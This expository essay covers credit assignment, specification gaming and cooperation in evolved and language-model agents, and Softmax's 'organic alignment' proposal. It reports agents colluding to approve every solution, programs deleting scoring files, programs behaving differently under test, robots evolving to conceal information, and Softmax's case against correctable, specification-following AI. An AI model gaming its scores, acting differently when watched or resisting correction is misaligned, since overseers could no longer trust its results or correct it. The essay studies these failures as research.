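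Chen and colleagues ran into the old difficulty of learning in a large team when they lengthened the chain of agents. They split the runs for each opening message in half and checked whether both halves ranked the alternative messages the same way. The correlation was 0.64 with two agents, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten. The noise roughly doubled between the shortest and longest chains, but the correlation fell mainly because the choice of opening message hardly affected the final answer in longer chains. With 16 runs for each of ten messages, a builder would need 160 partial reruns per problem and, in a long chain, would learn almost nothing about the first agent.

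Reruns also require a complete record of everything the agents read. If an agent has changed an outside database, restoring the conversation won't restore the database. And because the other agents' behaviour stays fixed, a message that would be excellent if the next agent also changed its behaviour earns little credit, like action a in the climbing game.

*CoMAS* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) divides credit without reruns or known answers. One agent proposes a solution, another criticizes it, and a third gives a score from 1 to 3. A score of 3 means that the solution is right and the criticism is unhelpful, so the solver earns 1 and the critic 0. A score of 1 reverses the rewards, and a score of 2 gives the solver and critic 0.5 each. The rewards reflect who won the argument rather than what each agent contributed, so a critic that honestly confirms a correct solution earns nothing.

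Training improved a small model in every set-up Xue and colleagues tested, usually by a point or two. The largest gain came when several agents worked on school mathematics problems in conversation, where accuracy rose from 52.6% to 72.4%. But the trained team still did worse than the untrained model working alone, which scored 84%.

Taking out parts of the system revealed a failure much like Hayek's. In the full version, the solver's and critic's rewards always add up to 1, so they can't both gain by agreeing. Without the separate scorer, they could, and the agents learned to approve every solution. Their rewards climbed towards the maximum, which taken alone would have looked like success, but their accuracy fell below that of the untrained model. Without the critic, the agents that judged solutions became steadily stricter, and accuracy again fell below the starting level.

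Agents that understand their rewards may also decide that helping isn't worth it. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tested this with a two-agent game. An agent can earn 0.35 by answering its own question, or give that up and pay a fee to uncover a danger in the other agent's case. Success is worth 1.0 to the team. If the fee is 0.20, the helper gives up 0.55 in total and the team gains 0.45. But a helper that receives only half of the 1.0 loses 0.05.

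GPT-5.6 Sol followed this arithmetic closely, never helping when its share was just below the break-even point and always helping when it was just above. Claude Fable 5 helped in 97.9% of the cases where it would lose by doing so, although it understood the payoffs perfectly. When both agents acted freely instead of one following a script, Fable 5 helped at a loss less often, about 56% of the time when the fee was zero and 6% when it was 0.15. A difference reward would remove the conflict, because it would credit the helper with the full 1.0.

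Malenfant also used an automatic method to rewrite the agents' prompts to raise the game's score. With the model Muse Spark 1.1, team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the share of cases in which agents paid to look for the danger fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. In the training cases, the option with the highest visible value was always the dangerous one, and the rewritten prompts relied on this pattern. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed the link between value and danger, and to zero when the lowest-valued option became the dangerous one.

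To fix this, Malenfant trained the agents on pairs of cases with identical text but different hidden dangers, so they could not find the danger by reading the text alone. Malenfant then credited each look with what it added to the result, minus a penalty for looking. Agents trained this way kept looking for the danger whichever option held it. Muse Spark 1.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 completed the whole sequence of looking, warning and choosing safely. Three smaller models also learned to look, but often failed to act on the warnings they received.

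## Stating the goal and catching loopholes

Dividing a team's credit correctly helps only if the team's score measures what the builder wants. Someone who programs a lift by hand can start from a loose goal like "keep waits short", because a programmer would never think of abandoning the top floor. A builder who lets the agents work out the behaviour themselves needs a score that rules this out. Suppose the score is the average wait of everyone who boards. If ninety people on the lower floors wait 20 seconds each and ten people on the top floor wait 120 seconds, the average is 30 seconds. If the lift never visits the top floor, those ten people take the stairs and aren't counted, so the average falls to 20 seconds and selection keeps the lift that skips them.

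This is specification gaming, like the box surfing in hide-and-seek. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, collected 32 first-hand accounts of evolution surprising the people who ran it. In these four, the score looked perfectly sensible beforehand:

| What the builders wanted | What they measured | What evolved |
|---|---|---|
| simulated creatures that walk | average speed over the ground in ten simulated seconds | tall, stiff creatures that fall over |
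| a repaired sorting program | whether the output was in order | a program that always returns an empty list |
| networks that learn which foods are poisonous | correct choices to eat or refuse | networks that mostly ignore the food and take turns eating and refusing |
| good play at five-in-a-row on an endless board | games won | a move so far away that the opponent's program runs out of memory |

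The walking creatures were an early attempt by Karl Sims. Falling wins because it scores well from the start, when no creature can walk. Suppose a clumsy crawler covers 1 metre in ten seconds, scoring 0.1 metres per second. If a 10-metre tower topples in the same time, its centre lands 5 metres away and it scores 0.5 metres per second. Selection then favours taller towers, and legs never evolve.

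The food networks exploited an unintended pattern. The researchers had always alternated food and poison, so a network could be right every time by alternating its answers, without using any information about the item. Randomizing the order solved the problem, because alternating answers would then be right only half the time.

The board game shows that builders who set up agents as rivals can define winning badly, even when that is all they have to define. The opposing programs enlarged their stored board to include the distant square, crashed, and forfeited the game.

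GenProg, the system behind the empty list, repairs faulty programs by evolving them. In another GenProg experiment, the score compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One program deleted the files, and every program then received a perfect score. No improvement to the scoring formula would have fixed this, because the programs could still reach the files used to score them.

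Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, so the stories don't show how often scores fail. Not every surprise was a failure. One team evolved ways for a six-legged robot to walk with each foot on the ground for a given share of the time, and assumed it couldn't walk without any of its feet touching the ground. The robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. This met the target exactly, and it could be useful for a robot with broken legs.

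### A program that rewrites its own code

Language-model agents raise the same problem. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, evolved agents that write software and whose own code is the thing that changes. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Nobody can supply such proofs for practical changes, so the newer system tests each change instead:

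1. Choose a parent from the archive, which at first holds a single agent. A high score raises an agent's chances and having many children lowers them, but every agent keeps some chance.
2. The parent reads the records of its own test runs and proposes one new feature.
3. It adds the feature to a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The child attempts ten coding tasks. If it can still edit code it joins the archive, and more promising children attempt larger sets of tasks.

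The underlying language model never changes. After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent's score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real bugs in software projects. In a separate run, the score on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had gained better tools, such as one that replaces an exact piece of text instead of overwriting the whole file. They had also started attempting a task several times and having a model pick the best attempt.

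Keeping an archive of earlier agents improved the results. The best agent's ancestors included two that scored worse than their parents, and a search that always built on the latest version did worse. Progress also tapered off quickly when the original agent made all the modifications.

In a further experiment with a different score, some variants improved the score without improving the work.

Zhang and colleagues also assume that an agent with a higher coding score will be better at modifying itself. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides the search by an agent's clade, meaning the agent and its descendants. An agent that scores 30% and has children averaging 45% can then rank higher than one that scores 40% and has children averaging 35%.

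People still set the rules for how the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps its archive and chooses parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes later systems, such as Hyperagents, that can also edit the procedure for making modifications. As more parts become editable, builders can assume that fewer of them have stayed the same.

### Four checks and their limits

Suppose a builder scores delivery robots by how many parcels pass a scanner at the exit. The builder also counts the deliveries that customers confirm, but doesn't use that count to select robots.

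| Generation | Scans per hour (the score) | Confirmed deliveries per hour (held out) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 39 |
| 20 | 60 | 58 |
| 30 | 75 | 72 |
| 40 | 160 | 21 |

**Held-out measures.** Generation 40 looks like the best so far on the scans alone, but the second column shows that something has gone wrong. The Polyglot results show a milder case. The score rose 24 points, from 14.0% to 38.0%, on the 50 tasks used during the search, but only 16.5 points on the full benchmark. With only 50 tasks, luck typically moves a score by about 7 points, and the top scorer among many agents tends to be a lucky one.

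Moving an agent to a different benchmark is a harder test of general skill. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as high as the agent evolved on Polyglot itself. The Polyglot agent scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench, a gain of 4.5 points, compared with 30 for the agent evolved on SWE-bench. Zhang and colleagues take both results as signs of general skill, but the second is weak evidence.

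A held-out measure becomes less reliable the more the builder uses it to reject designs. If the builder rejects every design with few deliveries confirmed by customers, that count becomes part of the score. Suppose one cheating design in a hundred also happens to get a high count. A builder who screens five cheating designs will probably let none through, but one who screens 500 should expect to let through about five.

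**Inspecting the winners** can reveal loopholes. Anyone who watches the robots of generation 40 will see them carrying the same parcel back and forth past the scanner. A good time to look is when the score suddenly jumps. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, and nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They applied so much force that the number overflowed the computer's memory and sometimes registered as zero.

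But spotting a bad result can take expertise. One evolutionary search looked for underground rock layouts that would explain the echoes of test explosions. The layouts it found scored very well, and it took an expert to see that they were absurd. An odd result can also be correct. Babak Hodjat's system evolved a solution to a signal-routing problem that seemed to have too few rules to work. His team suspected that it exploited a loophole, but they tested every possible case and found no errors.

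Varying the test, by moving the scanner or changing the parcels, would expose robots that rely on one arrangement. Charles Ofria ran into the problem with a fixed test when he tried to stop a population of self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation appeared, his system measured the mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Speeds stayed level for a while and then rose, because the test always used the same inputs and the programs had evolved to stop copying when those inputs appeared. But agents can adapt to a varied test as well.

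Ofria then drew the inputs at random, as in the normal environment. The programs evolved to perform their speed-boosting tasks only some of the time. A program that performs them half the time has a 50% chance of passing one test and only a 0.1% chance of passing ten. But a program that performs them 5% of the time has a 60% chance of passing ten, so repeating the test can favour rarer misbehaviour instead of ending it. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking how fast each line of descent was actually copying itself and removing any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

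**A score may need more than one revision.** The delivery builder can count each parcel once, but the robots may then drop parcels just past the scanner. Peter Krcah had a similar problem when he evolved creatures to jump. He first scored the greatest height of the creature's centre of gravity, and some runs produced tall towers that never moved. He then scored the height reached by whichever block had started lowest, and a creature evolved with a heavy head on a long pole. It kicked its foot off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air. It scored nearly ten times better than before without jumping.

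Revising the goal often works. Sims gave his creatures time to fall over before he began measuring, and GenProg's users eventually got properly repaired programs. But fixing one loophole doesn't show that it was the last. When William Punch worked with physicists to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, the winning arrangements put every atom at the same point in space. The physicists corrected their model, but the next winners broke another physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

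Some requirements are better set as separate conditions than included in the score. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separates an update's usefulness from permission to adopt it. Suppose an office agent learns to book travel faster by no longer asking for confirmation. If confirmation is worth a few points in a combined score, the time saved can outweigh it. A separate condition requiring confirmation would reject the update however much time it saved. An agent can't trade such a condition away, but the condition, like the score, covers only what somebody thought to write down.

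### Searching without a fixed goal

All four checks require the builder to know what the agents are for. In an open-ended search, nobody has decided that, so there is no stated purpose to compare a winning agent with.

People give up the goal because aiming at it can stop them from reaching it. Kenneth Stanley was breeding pictures on Picbreeder, a website where users choose which images reproduce, when he noticed that the eyes of an alien face had moved down and now looked like wheels. He soon bred a picture of a car. A program that scored images by how much they looked like a car would probably have discarded the face. This led him to novelty search, which selects whatever differs most from what came before.

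Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, ask whether anyone can control such a search without losing its creativity. They distinguish three levels:

- **Ideal objective:** what the experimenter hopes for, such as a helpful general intelligence, including the unspoken wish that it do no harm.
- **Explicit incentives:** what the program actually rewards, such as surviving and reproducing.
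- **Agent incentives:** what the agents themselves come to seek, as animals seek food.

In ordinary training, the explicit incentive is close to the ideal objective. For example, someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In an open-ended search, the explicit incentive is a guess about which conditions will eventually lead to something good. A builder can see within minutes that a creature is falling instead of walking, but may need thousands of generations to find out that rewarding survival was a mistake.

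Ecoffet and colleagues compare two societies that both want to develop a certain technology. One lets scientists study anything and share everything. In the other, an agency assigns the topics and restricts what scientists tell each other. The free society will probably discover more, including weapons, while the controlled one may discover very little. POET, the obstacle-course generator described earlier, is much like the controlled society. It has only a few fixed kinds of obstacle, so it will never produce an interesting course or one that is dangerous in an unforeseen way.

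They also argue that it may be desirable for agents to depart from their incentives. Reason evolved because it helped people survive and reproduce, and people now use it to pursue justice, art and love. If the goal of evolution had been to produce a beneficial general intelligence, this departure would count as a success. But the people judging the result are themselves products of evolution. A designer who wanted people to have as many descendants as possible would call it a loss of control. The example shows that agents can approve of what they have become, which gives little reassurance to a builder who wants something specific from them.

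Their suggestions are mostly experiments:

- **Replay the search.** Run it for a while, copy the whole population into separate runs with different random numbers, and see how far the runs diverge. If 19 of 20 copies end with similar agents, the outcome was largely settled when the builder made the copies. If they end in 20 different places, no single run is a guide to the next.
- **Look for levers.** Vary the conditions widely to find any that reliably steer the outcome, or train a controller to choose incentives for a given objective.
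- **Involve people.** Let them choose parents, change incentives or stop a harmful agent, and train models of their preferences to help, since people are too slow to judge everything.
- **Avoid bad regions.** As a benchmark, find as many new robot behaviours as possible without ever trying one that hits a wall.
- **Automate interpretation.** Build tools that explain unfamiliar designs, because a search may invent them faster than people can study them.

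Ecoffet and colleagues offer "few confident recommendations". Examples from biology give mixed evidence about control. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, but cane toads released in Australia to control a pest did great ecological damage and did not affect the pest.

*Position* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026) argues that the difficulty is part of the definition of open-endedness. It counts a system as open-ended only if, whatever an observer knows today, some of the system's later products will be harder to predict. A safety certificate issued today can therefore expire. But the definition also requires that an observer who keeps watching gets better at predicting what comes next, so continued observation is worthwhile, though the observer may not learn fast enough. The argument applies fully only to an ideal system that produces novelty forever, which POET does not.

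### A wrong score and a wrong aim

The score can misstate the goal, as it did for the falling creatures. Even if the score is right, the agents can come to pursue something else that happened to go with high scores. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls avoiding the first failure the outer alignment problem and avoiding the second the inner alignment problem.

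They illustrate the second with a maze. An agent earns 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training is red. One agent might seek doors and another might seek red things. Both would score 1,000 in a thousand training mazes, so the builder could not tell them apart by their scores. If the doors are then blue and the mazes also contain red boxes, the first agent still finds the doors, while the second skilfully navigates to the boxes. Revising the score would not help, because it was already correct. The builder needs to vary the colours of the doors during training.

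Hubinger and colleagues limit the inner problem to agents that search possible actions or plans for ones that serve an objective of their own. The food networks in the earlier table also did the right thing for the wrong reason, but they had only a habit, which stops working in a random sequence. An agent with a wrong aim is more worrying because it can find new and competent ways to pursue that aim in surroundings where nobody has tested it.

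### The argument from human evolution

Human evolution is the best-known evidence for the second failure. Roughly speaking, evolution selected people for inclusive genetic fitness, meaning success in passing on their genes, including through relatives. People generally aim instead for things that used to go with reproduction, such as food, sex and company, and many now use contraception or choose to have no children. If such long selection for one goal produced minds with other goals, a builder's selection might too. Hubinger and colleagues call this an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, but they don't expect it to survive intense scrutiny.

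Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, replies that evolution selected genomes rather than training human behaviour directly. Genomes specify a brain that learns and the rewards it learns from. Each person then learns what to want during their lifetime, and most of that learning is lost when they die. If the brain updates twice a second, it updates about 1.2 billion times in twenty years, while evolution takes one step of selection per generation.

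On this view, a modern person who loves ice cream is not an ancient hunter who was trained on one diet and then moved to another. The two are separate products of similar learning machinery, and they grew up with different rewards. Ordinary AI training adjusts the system that will later be used, so Pope thinks the human case says nothing about how far such a system will stray. To repeat evolution's result for the same reasons, he argues, developers would have to do three things:

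- deliberately create an inner learner whose own objective doesn't mention human values
- give it billions of times more optimization than the outer process
- let it run without supervision

*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that these conditions are too strict. An inner learner could arise without anyone intending it, and it might need only to be better than the outer process at the things that matter, not a billion times stronger. The essay also argues that if people had turned out to strive consciously for genetic fitness, that would have been reassuring, so the fact that they don't must be at least somewhat worrying.

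That seems right as a point about evidence, but it leaves open how much the human case should count. Pope attributes the mismatch to a feature that most AI training lacks, which makes the human case weak evidence about such training, but still some evidence.

Another reply, *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, questions whether anything went wrong, since human intelligence enormously increased our genetic success. The essay argues that if intelligent species tended to lose interest in reproducing and die out, we should find ruins left by intelligent dinosaurs or other extinct animals. But we would also find no ruins if intelligence had hardly ever evolved, so their absence is weak evidence. The stronger point is that a system whose aims differ from the original goal can still do well by that goal, at least for a long time.

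### Where selection acts on coevolved agents

What the builder selects determines which side of this dispute applies to a coevolved population. Sorting networks and Core War warriors don't learn during their lifetimes, so selection acts directly on their behaviour. The hide-and-seek agents did learn, but training adjusted the same networks throughout. Pope's reply applies in both cases, and the maze is a better guide than human history to what can go wrong.

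Other projects select learning machinery, and Clune's second pillar, the search for a learning method, does so on purpose. If each new agent starts fresh and takes 10,000 learning steps before selection acts once, the ratio of learning steps to selection steps is 10,000 to 1. That is far below Pope's billions but far above the ratio in one method he mentions, which used 10 to 40 times more computing on the inner learning than on the outer process. Later researchers removed almost all of that inner learning and got about the same performance. Pope expects developers to avoid large ratios because they waste computing power. A builder who wants to evolve new kinds of learner may accept the waste, which would make the human case more relevant.

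The Darwin Gödel Machine falls somewhere between these. Each child agent inherits its parent's edited code rather than starting from scratch, and people can read every edit.

A builder can find out where a wrong aim comes from by raising agents in one setting and testing them in another. Suppose two designs have evolved for many generations among red doors, and agents of both designs also learn during their lives. The table gives the share of trials in which they reach a door.

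| Raised among | Tested among | Design X | Design Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| red doors | red doors | 98% | 98% |
| red doors | blue doors | 30% | 30% |
| blue doors | blue doors | 97% | 32% |

The first two rows are the same for both designs, so a builder who looked only at those would treat the designs alike. The third row shows that design X learns to seek whatever colour of door it grows up with, so raising it among doors of many colours should help. Design Y seeks red doors even after growing up among blue ones. Selection has built that preference into the way it learns, so raising it differently won't remove the preference. The builder has to change the conditions of selection and evolve it again.

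Coevolution makes this comparison harder because agents also learn from each other. If the companions change between generations, a young agent gets a different upbringing even when the doors stay the same. The builder can control for this by raising every test group with the same companions from the archive.

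## Selecting for cooperation, and finding out whom it covers

Suppose one warehouse robot stops to free another's jammed wheel. The helper loses two deliveries, and the robot it frees makes five it would otherwise have missed, so the warehouse gains three. But if the builder copies the robots with the most deliveries, helping lowers the helper's chance of being copied. A difference reward would credit the helper with the warehouse's gain. Helping can also spread without anyone calculating credit, as long as enough of the help reaches agents that run the same program as the helper.

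### When help can evolve

In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton worked out how much is enough. Help spreads through a population when

r × b > c

Here c is what the help costs the helper and b is what the receiver gains, both measured in offspring or copies. The relatedness r measures how much more alike the two are, genetically, than members of the population usually are. It is 1 for clones in a mixed population and 0 for strangers. If each delivery earns a robot one copy in the next generation, freeing the wheel has c = 2 and b = 5:

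| Helper and receiver | r × b − c | Does helping spread? |
|---|---|---|
| clones, r = 1 | 5 − 2 = 3 | yes |
| r = 0.5 | 2.5 − 2 = 0.5 | yes |
| r = 0.25 | 1.25 − 2 = −0.75 | no |
| unrelated, r = 0 | 0 − 2 = −2 | no |

A robot that frees its clone gives up two copies of its program and gains five copies of the same program through the clone. But if every robot in the population runs that program, selection has no variation to act on. Cloning encourages help only when groups of clones compete with groups that run different programs.

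Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, tested the rule on simulated robots. Groups of eight pushed food items to a white wall. A small neural network with 33 adjustable connections controlled each robot, and one of its outputs determined whether the robot kept the reward for an item or shared it. A robot that kept the reward earned c points. If it shared the reward, it earned nothing and the other seven split b points equally.

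The researchers set relatedness by cloning. In a group with seven copies of one robot and one outsider, each copy has six copies of itself among its seven companions and the outsider has none, so the average relatedness is (7 × 6/7 + 0) / 8 = 0.75. They combined five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit and evolved 20 separate populations for 500 generations under each of the 25 combinations.

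Sharing became common when r was greater than c/b and rare when r was smaller. When the two were equal, sharing drifted, and populations ended up with very different levels of sharing. Unrelated robots hardly shared, even when the others would have gained a hundred times what the giver lost.

Waibel and colleagues set the costs and benefits of helping, then tested whether the rule still works when the link between program and behaviour is messy. Simple derivations assume that each mutation has a small effect, but over 40% of the medium-sized mutations they tried changed a robot's foraging by more than a quarter. The rule still predicted every outcome. The rule is harder to use outside such an experiment, because a builder has to estimate the costs and benefits, and both can change when several helpers achieve together what none could alone.

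The outsider grouped with seven clones received as much help as each clone did, because the experiment divided each shared reward equally and the robots could not recognize copies of themselves. If agents can tell copies from outsiders, selection favours those that help only their copies, according to Hamilton's rule.

Relatedness matters less when helping also benefits the helper. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (2010) calls such help cooperation, and reserves "altruism" for help that lowers the helper's own fitness. It describes groups of ten robots that deliver small tokens, which one robot can push, and large tokens, which need at least two. A small token earns 1 point for the robot that delivers it, and a large one earns 1 point for every robot in the group. Two robots can therefore earn their group 10 points by delivering one large token,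 or 2 points by delivering two small ones.

The review *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* (2024) reports that robots learned to work together to push large tokens when the arena held only those. When it held both large and small tokens, unrelated robots evolved to push the small ones and related robots the large ones. A builder who can't clone agents might therefore get teamwork by removing tasks that an agent can profit from alone.

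### Robots that stopped signalling

Unrelated agents can also evolve to withhold information. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, put ten simulated robots in an arena with a food source and a poison source. Both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only at very close range. It gained a point for each unit of time near the food and lost one for each unit near the poison. Every robot could also emit blue light without penalty, and the others could see it.

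In a first experiment, the robots had to flash blue light at random. As they became better at finding the food, more of them gathered near it, and their flashes made that area bluer than the rest of the arena. Robots then evolved to approach blue light, although none of them was choosing when to signal.

In the second experiment, the flashing could evolve too. For the first 16 generations, the blue light gave robots more and more information about where the food was. But only eight of the ten robots could feed at once, and they sometimes pushed each other away, so a robot that flashed at the food attracted rivals. That information then fell sharply until about generation 46. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of the robots never flashed near the food.

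The information never fell to zero. As flashing near the food became rarer, robots responded less to blue light. Flashing there then put a robot at less of a disadvantage, so selection against it weakened. About 11% of the robots still flashed more than half the time when near the food.

A builder who tested these robots at generation 16 would have concluded that they had learned to share information, but most of that sharing had disappeared thirty generations later. A builder can detect such a decline by continuing to record how often agents signal when they have something useful to report, compared with the rest of the time.

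The builder can also change the conditions that make the robots compete. Mitri and colleagues copied the best 20% of individual robots, mixed their offspring into random groups, and gave each group too little room at the food. More room would reduce the competition. Using groups of clones would raise relatedness (r), and scoring the whole group would remove the advantage a robot gets from feeding while a companion searches.

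### Selecting whole groups

Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection 14* describes how animal breeders ordinarily score and select individual animals. Breeders have also tried group selection, which scores and selects whole colonies or cages.

The difference matters when breeding laying hens, for example. Suppose nine peaceful hens share a cage and each lays 5 eggs a week, for a total of 45. In another cage, a bully lays 6 and her eight injured companions lay 2 each, for a total of 22. A breeder who selects the hen that lays the most eggs will pick the bully, but could get the peaceful hens by selecting the cage with the highest total instead.

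In 1996 the geneticist William Muir reported the results of selecting hens for breeding by whole cages. Yearly deaths fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the third, about the same as among unselected hens that lived alone. Yearly eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237. Muir kept families together, so cage-mates were relatives, and Hamilton's rule would also lead us to expect less harm between them.

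In the 1970s, Michael Wade selected flour beetle colonies for having few adults. The number of adults fell because the beetles ate eggs and larvae. Some biologists had thought that selection between groups would instead lead animals to breed with restraint when food was short.

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has used the beetles to argue against expecting restraint from group selection. A forum comment, *Are we really still beating up on group selectionism here, Eliezer?*, replies that the experiment proves group selection works, because the populations stayed low and it doesn't matter how. That is a fair reply for a biologist asking whether selection between groups has any effect, but how the populations stayed low usually matters a good deal to a builder. A dead larva improved the beetles' score, while a dead hen lowered her cage's score, so the hens' score happened to favour the behaviour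 the breeder wanted.

Group selection also gives the builder fewer scores to select on. The 1,600 robots in Waibel and colleagues' populations provide 1,600 individual scores per generation, but only 200 group scores. In both animal experiments, the score counted only the members of the group, so selection put no pressure on Muir's hens to become gentler towards hens from other cages. Likewise, selecting teams of warehouse robots for deliveries does not favor gentler behavior towards the people who work beside them.

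### Testing whom the help reaches

An agent that helps its teammates may be willing to help any agent in need, or only agents like itself. It may also be helping by accident, for example by pushing aside obstacles in its own path.

*Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* (2016) describes a way to distinguish deliberate help from accidental help. In each of ten runs, simulated robots evolved in pairs for 500 generations. Robots always paired with a clone evolved to help often, while those paired at random hardly helped. The researchers then made the partner invisible to the best robots, so that any help they gave was by chance. The robots that had evolved with random partners helped a visible partner less often than an invisible one, which means they were actively avoiding helping.

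A builder could run the same comparison with different kinds of partner. Suppose a warehouse robot helps at these rates:

| Partner in difficulty | Partner visible | Partner invisible |
|---|---|---|
| copy of the robot | 60% | 10% |
| robot with a different program | 57% | 10% |
| person | 4% | 10% |

The first two rows show that the robot helps other robots whatever program they run. If the builder had tested it only among robots, it would have seemed generally helpful. The last row shows that it avoids helping people, perhaps because people move unpredictably and collisions slow the robot down.

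A person and a robot don't share a program, so r is zero and Hamilton's rule alone gives no reason to expect robots to help people. Helping can still benefit a robot if people give something back. If a person rewards each act of help with a battery change worth three deliveries, a robot that gives up two deliveries to help gains one overall. Once the robots can change their own batteries, each act of help leaves them two deliveries worse off.

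### Organic alignment

The company Softmax, founded by Emmett Shear, David Bloomin and Adam Goldstein, centres its approach on this kind of dependence. Its April 2025 mission statement, *Align to flourish*, treats all alignment between individuals as a matter of shared fundamental goals. In organic alignment, the members of a group come to share the goal of the whole group's flourishing.

Softmax's main model is the body, where liver cells and muscle cells do different jobs but share the deeper goal of keeping the organism healthy. In its account, the cells form a new individual whose goals are more than the sum of theirs. Packs, families, companies and nations form in a similar way. People build such groups by intuition, with the help of flags, rituals and team-building exercises. Softmax wants to develop a mathematical theory of the process, much as builders who could rely on experience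 for houses need structural physics for skyscrapers.

Softmax contrasts organic alignment with "hierarchical" alignment, which it considers the usual approach at AI companies. Somebody writes rules or gives orders, and the AI obeys. This works until the rules or the person in charge are wrong, which will happen more often as the AI gets smarter, so control works best on the weak systems that need it least. An organically aligned agent keeps learning its role from the others, and Softmax expects it to get better at this as it gets smarter.

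The plan begins with reinforcement learning in simple game worlds, where agents learn to align in small groups. Each successful group then counts as a larger agent, and these larger agents form the next, more demanding training environment. After several rounds, the agents would be ready for organic alignment with people.

Hamilton's rule suggests that cooperation is unusually easy for the cells of a body. They descend from one fertilized egg, so their relatedness, r, is close to 1, and a cell that gives up reproducing still passes on its genes through the others. Cancer begins when a cell's genes change and it multiplies at the body's expense. Human teams are a better comparison for people and AI, because unrelated people do cooperate. They rely on reputation, laws and needing each other to do so, and they don't always succeed.

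### What Softmax has produced so far

The mission statement reports no experimental results. The talks listed in Softmax's *Media* include a July 2025 technical overview of how it uses reinforcement learning among many agents to evolve cooperation. None of the eight items listed in Softmax's *Writing* is presented as an experimental result. In two essays from October 2026, Shear and Bloomin discuss the wider field. *Origins of Trust* starts from the idea that every alignment plan ends with AI systems people trust, and contrasts two theories of where that trust comes from. *The Field of AI Alignment* compares the main approaches by their assumptions, who works on them, who funds them and where they are weakest.

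*Red Button, Blue Button* (Agarwal, April 2026) gives the fullest account of how the training might work. It discusses an online poll in which everyone privately presses one of two buttons. If more than half press blue, everybody lives. Otherwise, only those who pressed red live. Pressing red is always safe for the person who presses it. But among 100 people, nobody dies if 51 press blue, 10 die if 10 do, and 49 die if 49 do. The most people die when a group splits almost evenly because its members can't predict one another.

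Language models that answered quickly often chose blue, while models that reasoned at length more often chose red. Agarwal does not treat this as conclusive, since small changes in wording alter the answers. The proposed explanation is that training on mathematics and code teaches models to find the best move while holding everyone else's choice fixed. But how the rest of the population tends to decide matters more in the poll, and a model can't derive that from the payoffs.

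Softmax therefore wants to add another kind of training, which Agarwal calls "Reinforcement Learning from Social Evolution". Models became much better at coding once they could run programs and see the results, and Agarwal expects social reasoning to improve in a similar way if agents practise in worlds where reputation, bargaining and broken trust have consequences.

By late 2026, Softmax was running online leagues of multiplayer games for people and their coding agents. The leagues could supply the practice, but their rankings measure how well an agent plays, not whether it has taken on anyone else's flourishing as a goal.

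### Objections and replies

Online critics of the proposal have asked why cooperation among agents should extend to people. A tightly knit group of AIs might come to see humans as parasites on the larger whole. Human societies, which Softmax offers as a model, have also produced Stalin and Mao.

Shear answers that an AI can be safe only if it sees itself as part of human civilization and, on reflection, wants that civilization to flourish. This states what the training has to achieve but doesn't explain why it would succeed. The original plan makes the problem worse by adding people only at the last stage, after the agents have learned in many groups without them. The game leagues bring people in much earlier, which is at least a partial remedy.

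Agarwal acknowledges that the history of cooperating life includes cancer, slavery and factory farming, and that a world of many AIs may develop ways to "defect and conceal motivations faster in an arms race". The people who run factory farms cooperate very well with each other, but they depend little on any particular animal, even though the animals depend on them completely. Mitri and colleagues' robots also suggest that concealment doesn't require much intelligence, since networks with a few dozen connections evolved it within fifty generations.

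Other critics want an AI that follows a written specification and lets people correct it, and they don't see how social games could produce one. Softmax agrees that its method can't produce an AI that matches a fixed specification, and says this is intended. It argues that any specification is a simplified model of what is good, and will fail in circumstances far from the ones it was written for. Agarwal gives the example of a 13-year-old cousin who thought parents should need a licence, with "don't beat your kids" as an obvious requirement. A century ago, many people would have thought it equally obvious that good parents did beat their children. Softmax argues that obedience fails too, because people sometimes ask for bad things.

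One critic answered that an AI could reflectively endorse its values and still follow a specification and accept correction. That seems the stronger position for now, because people can compare behaviour with a written rule and find discrepancies, even though the rule itself can be wrong. Without a written rule, it is harder to tell whether an agent has outgrown its makers' mistakes or gone wrong.

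A third dispute concerns attack and defence. Shear says that failures of organic alignment look like cancer, whereas failures of hierarchical control look like coups. A body survives because its cells generally try to stay aligned and its immune system deals with those that don't. On this view, an AI that tries to take over everything has already become cancerous. The critic Shear was debating replied that this works only if attackers don't have too great an advantage over defenders.

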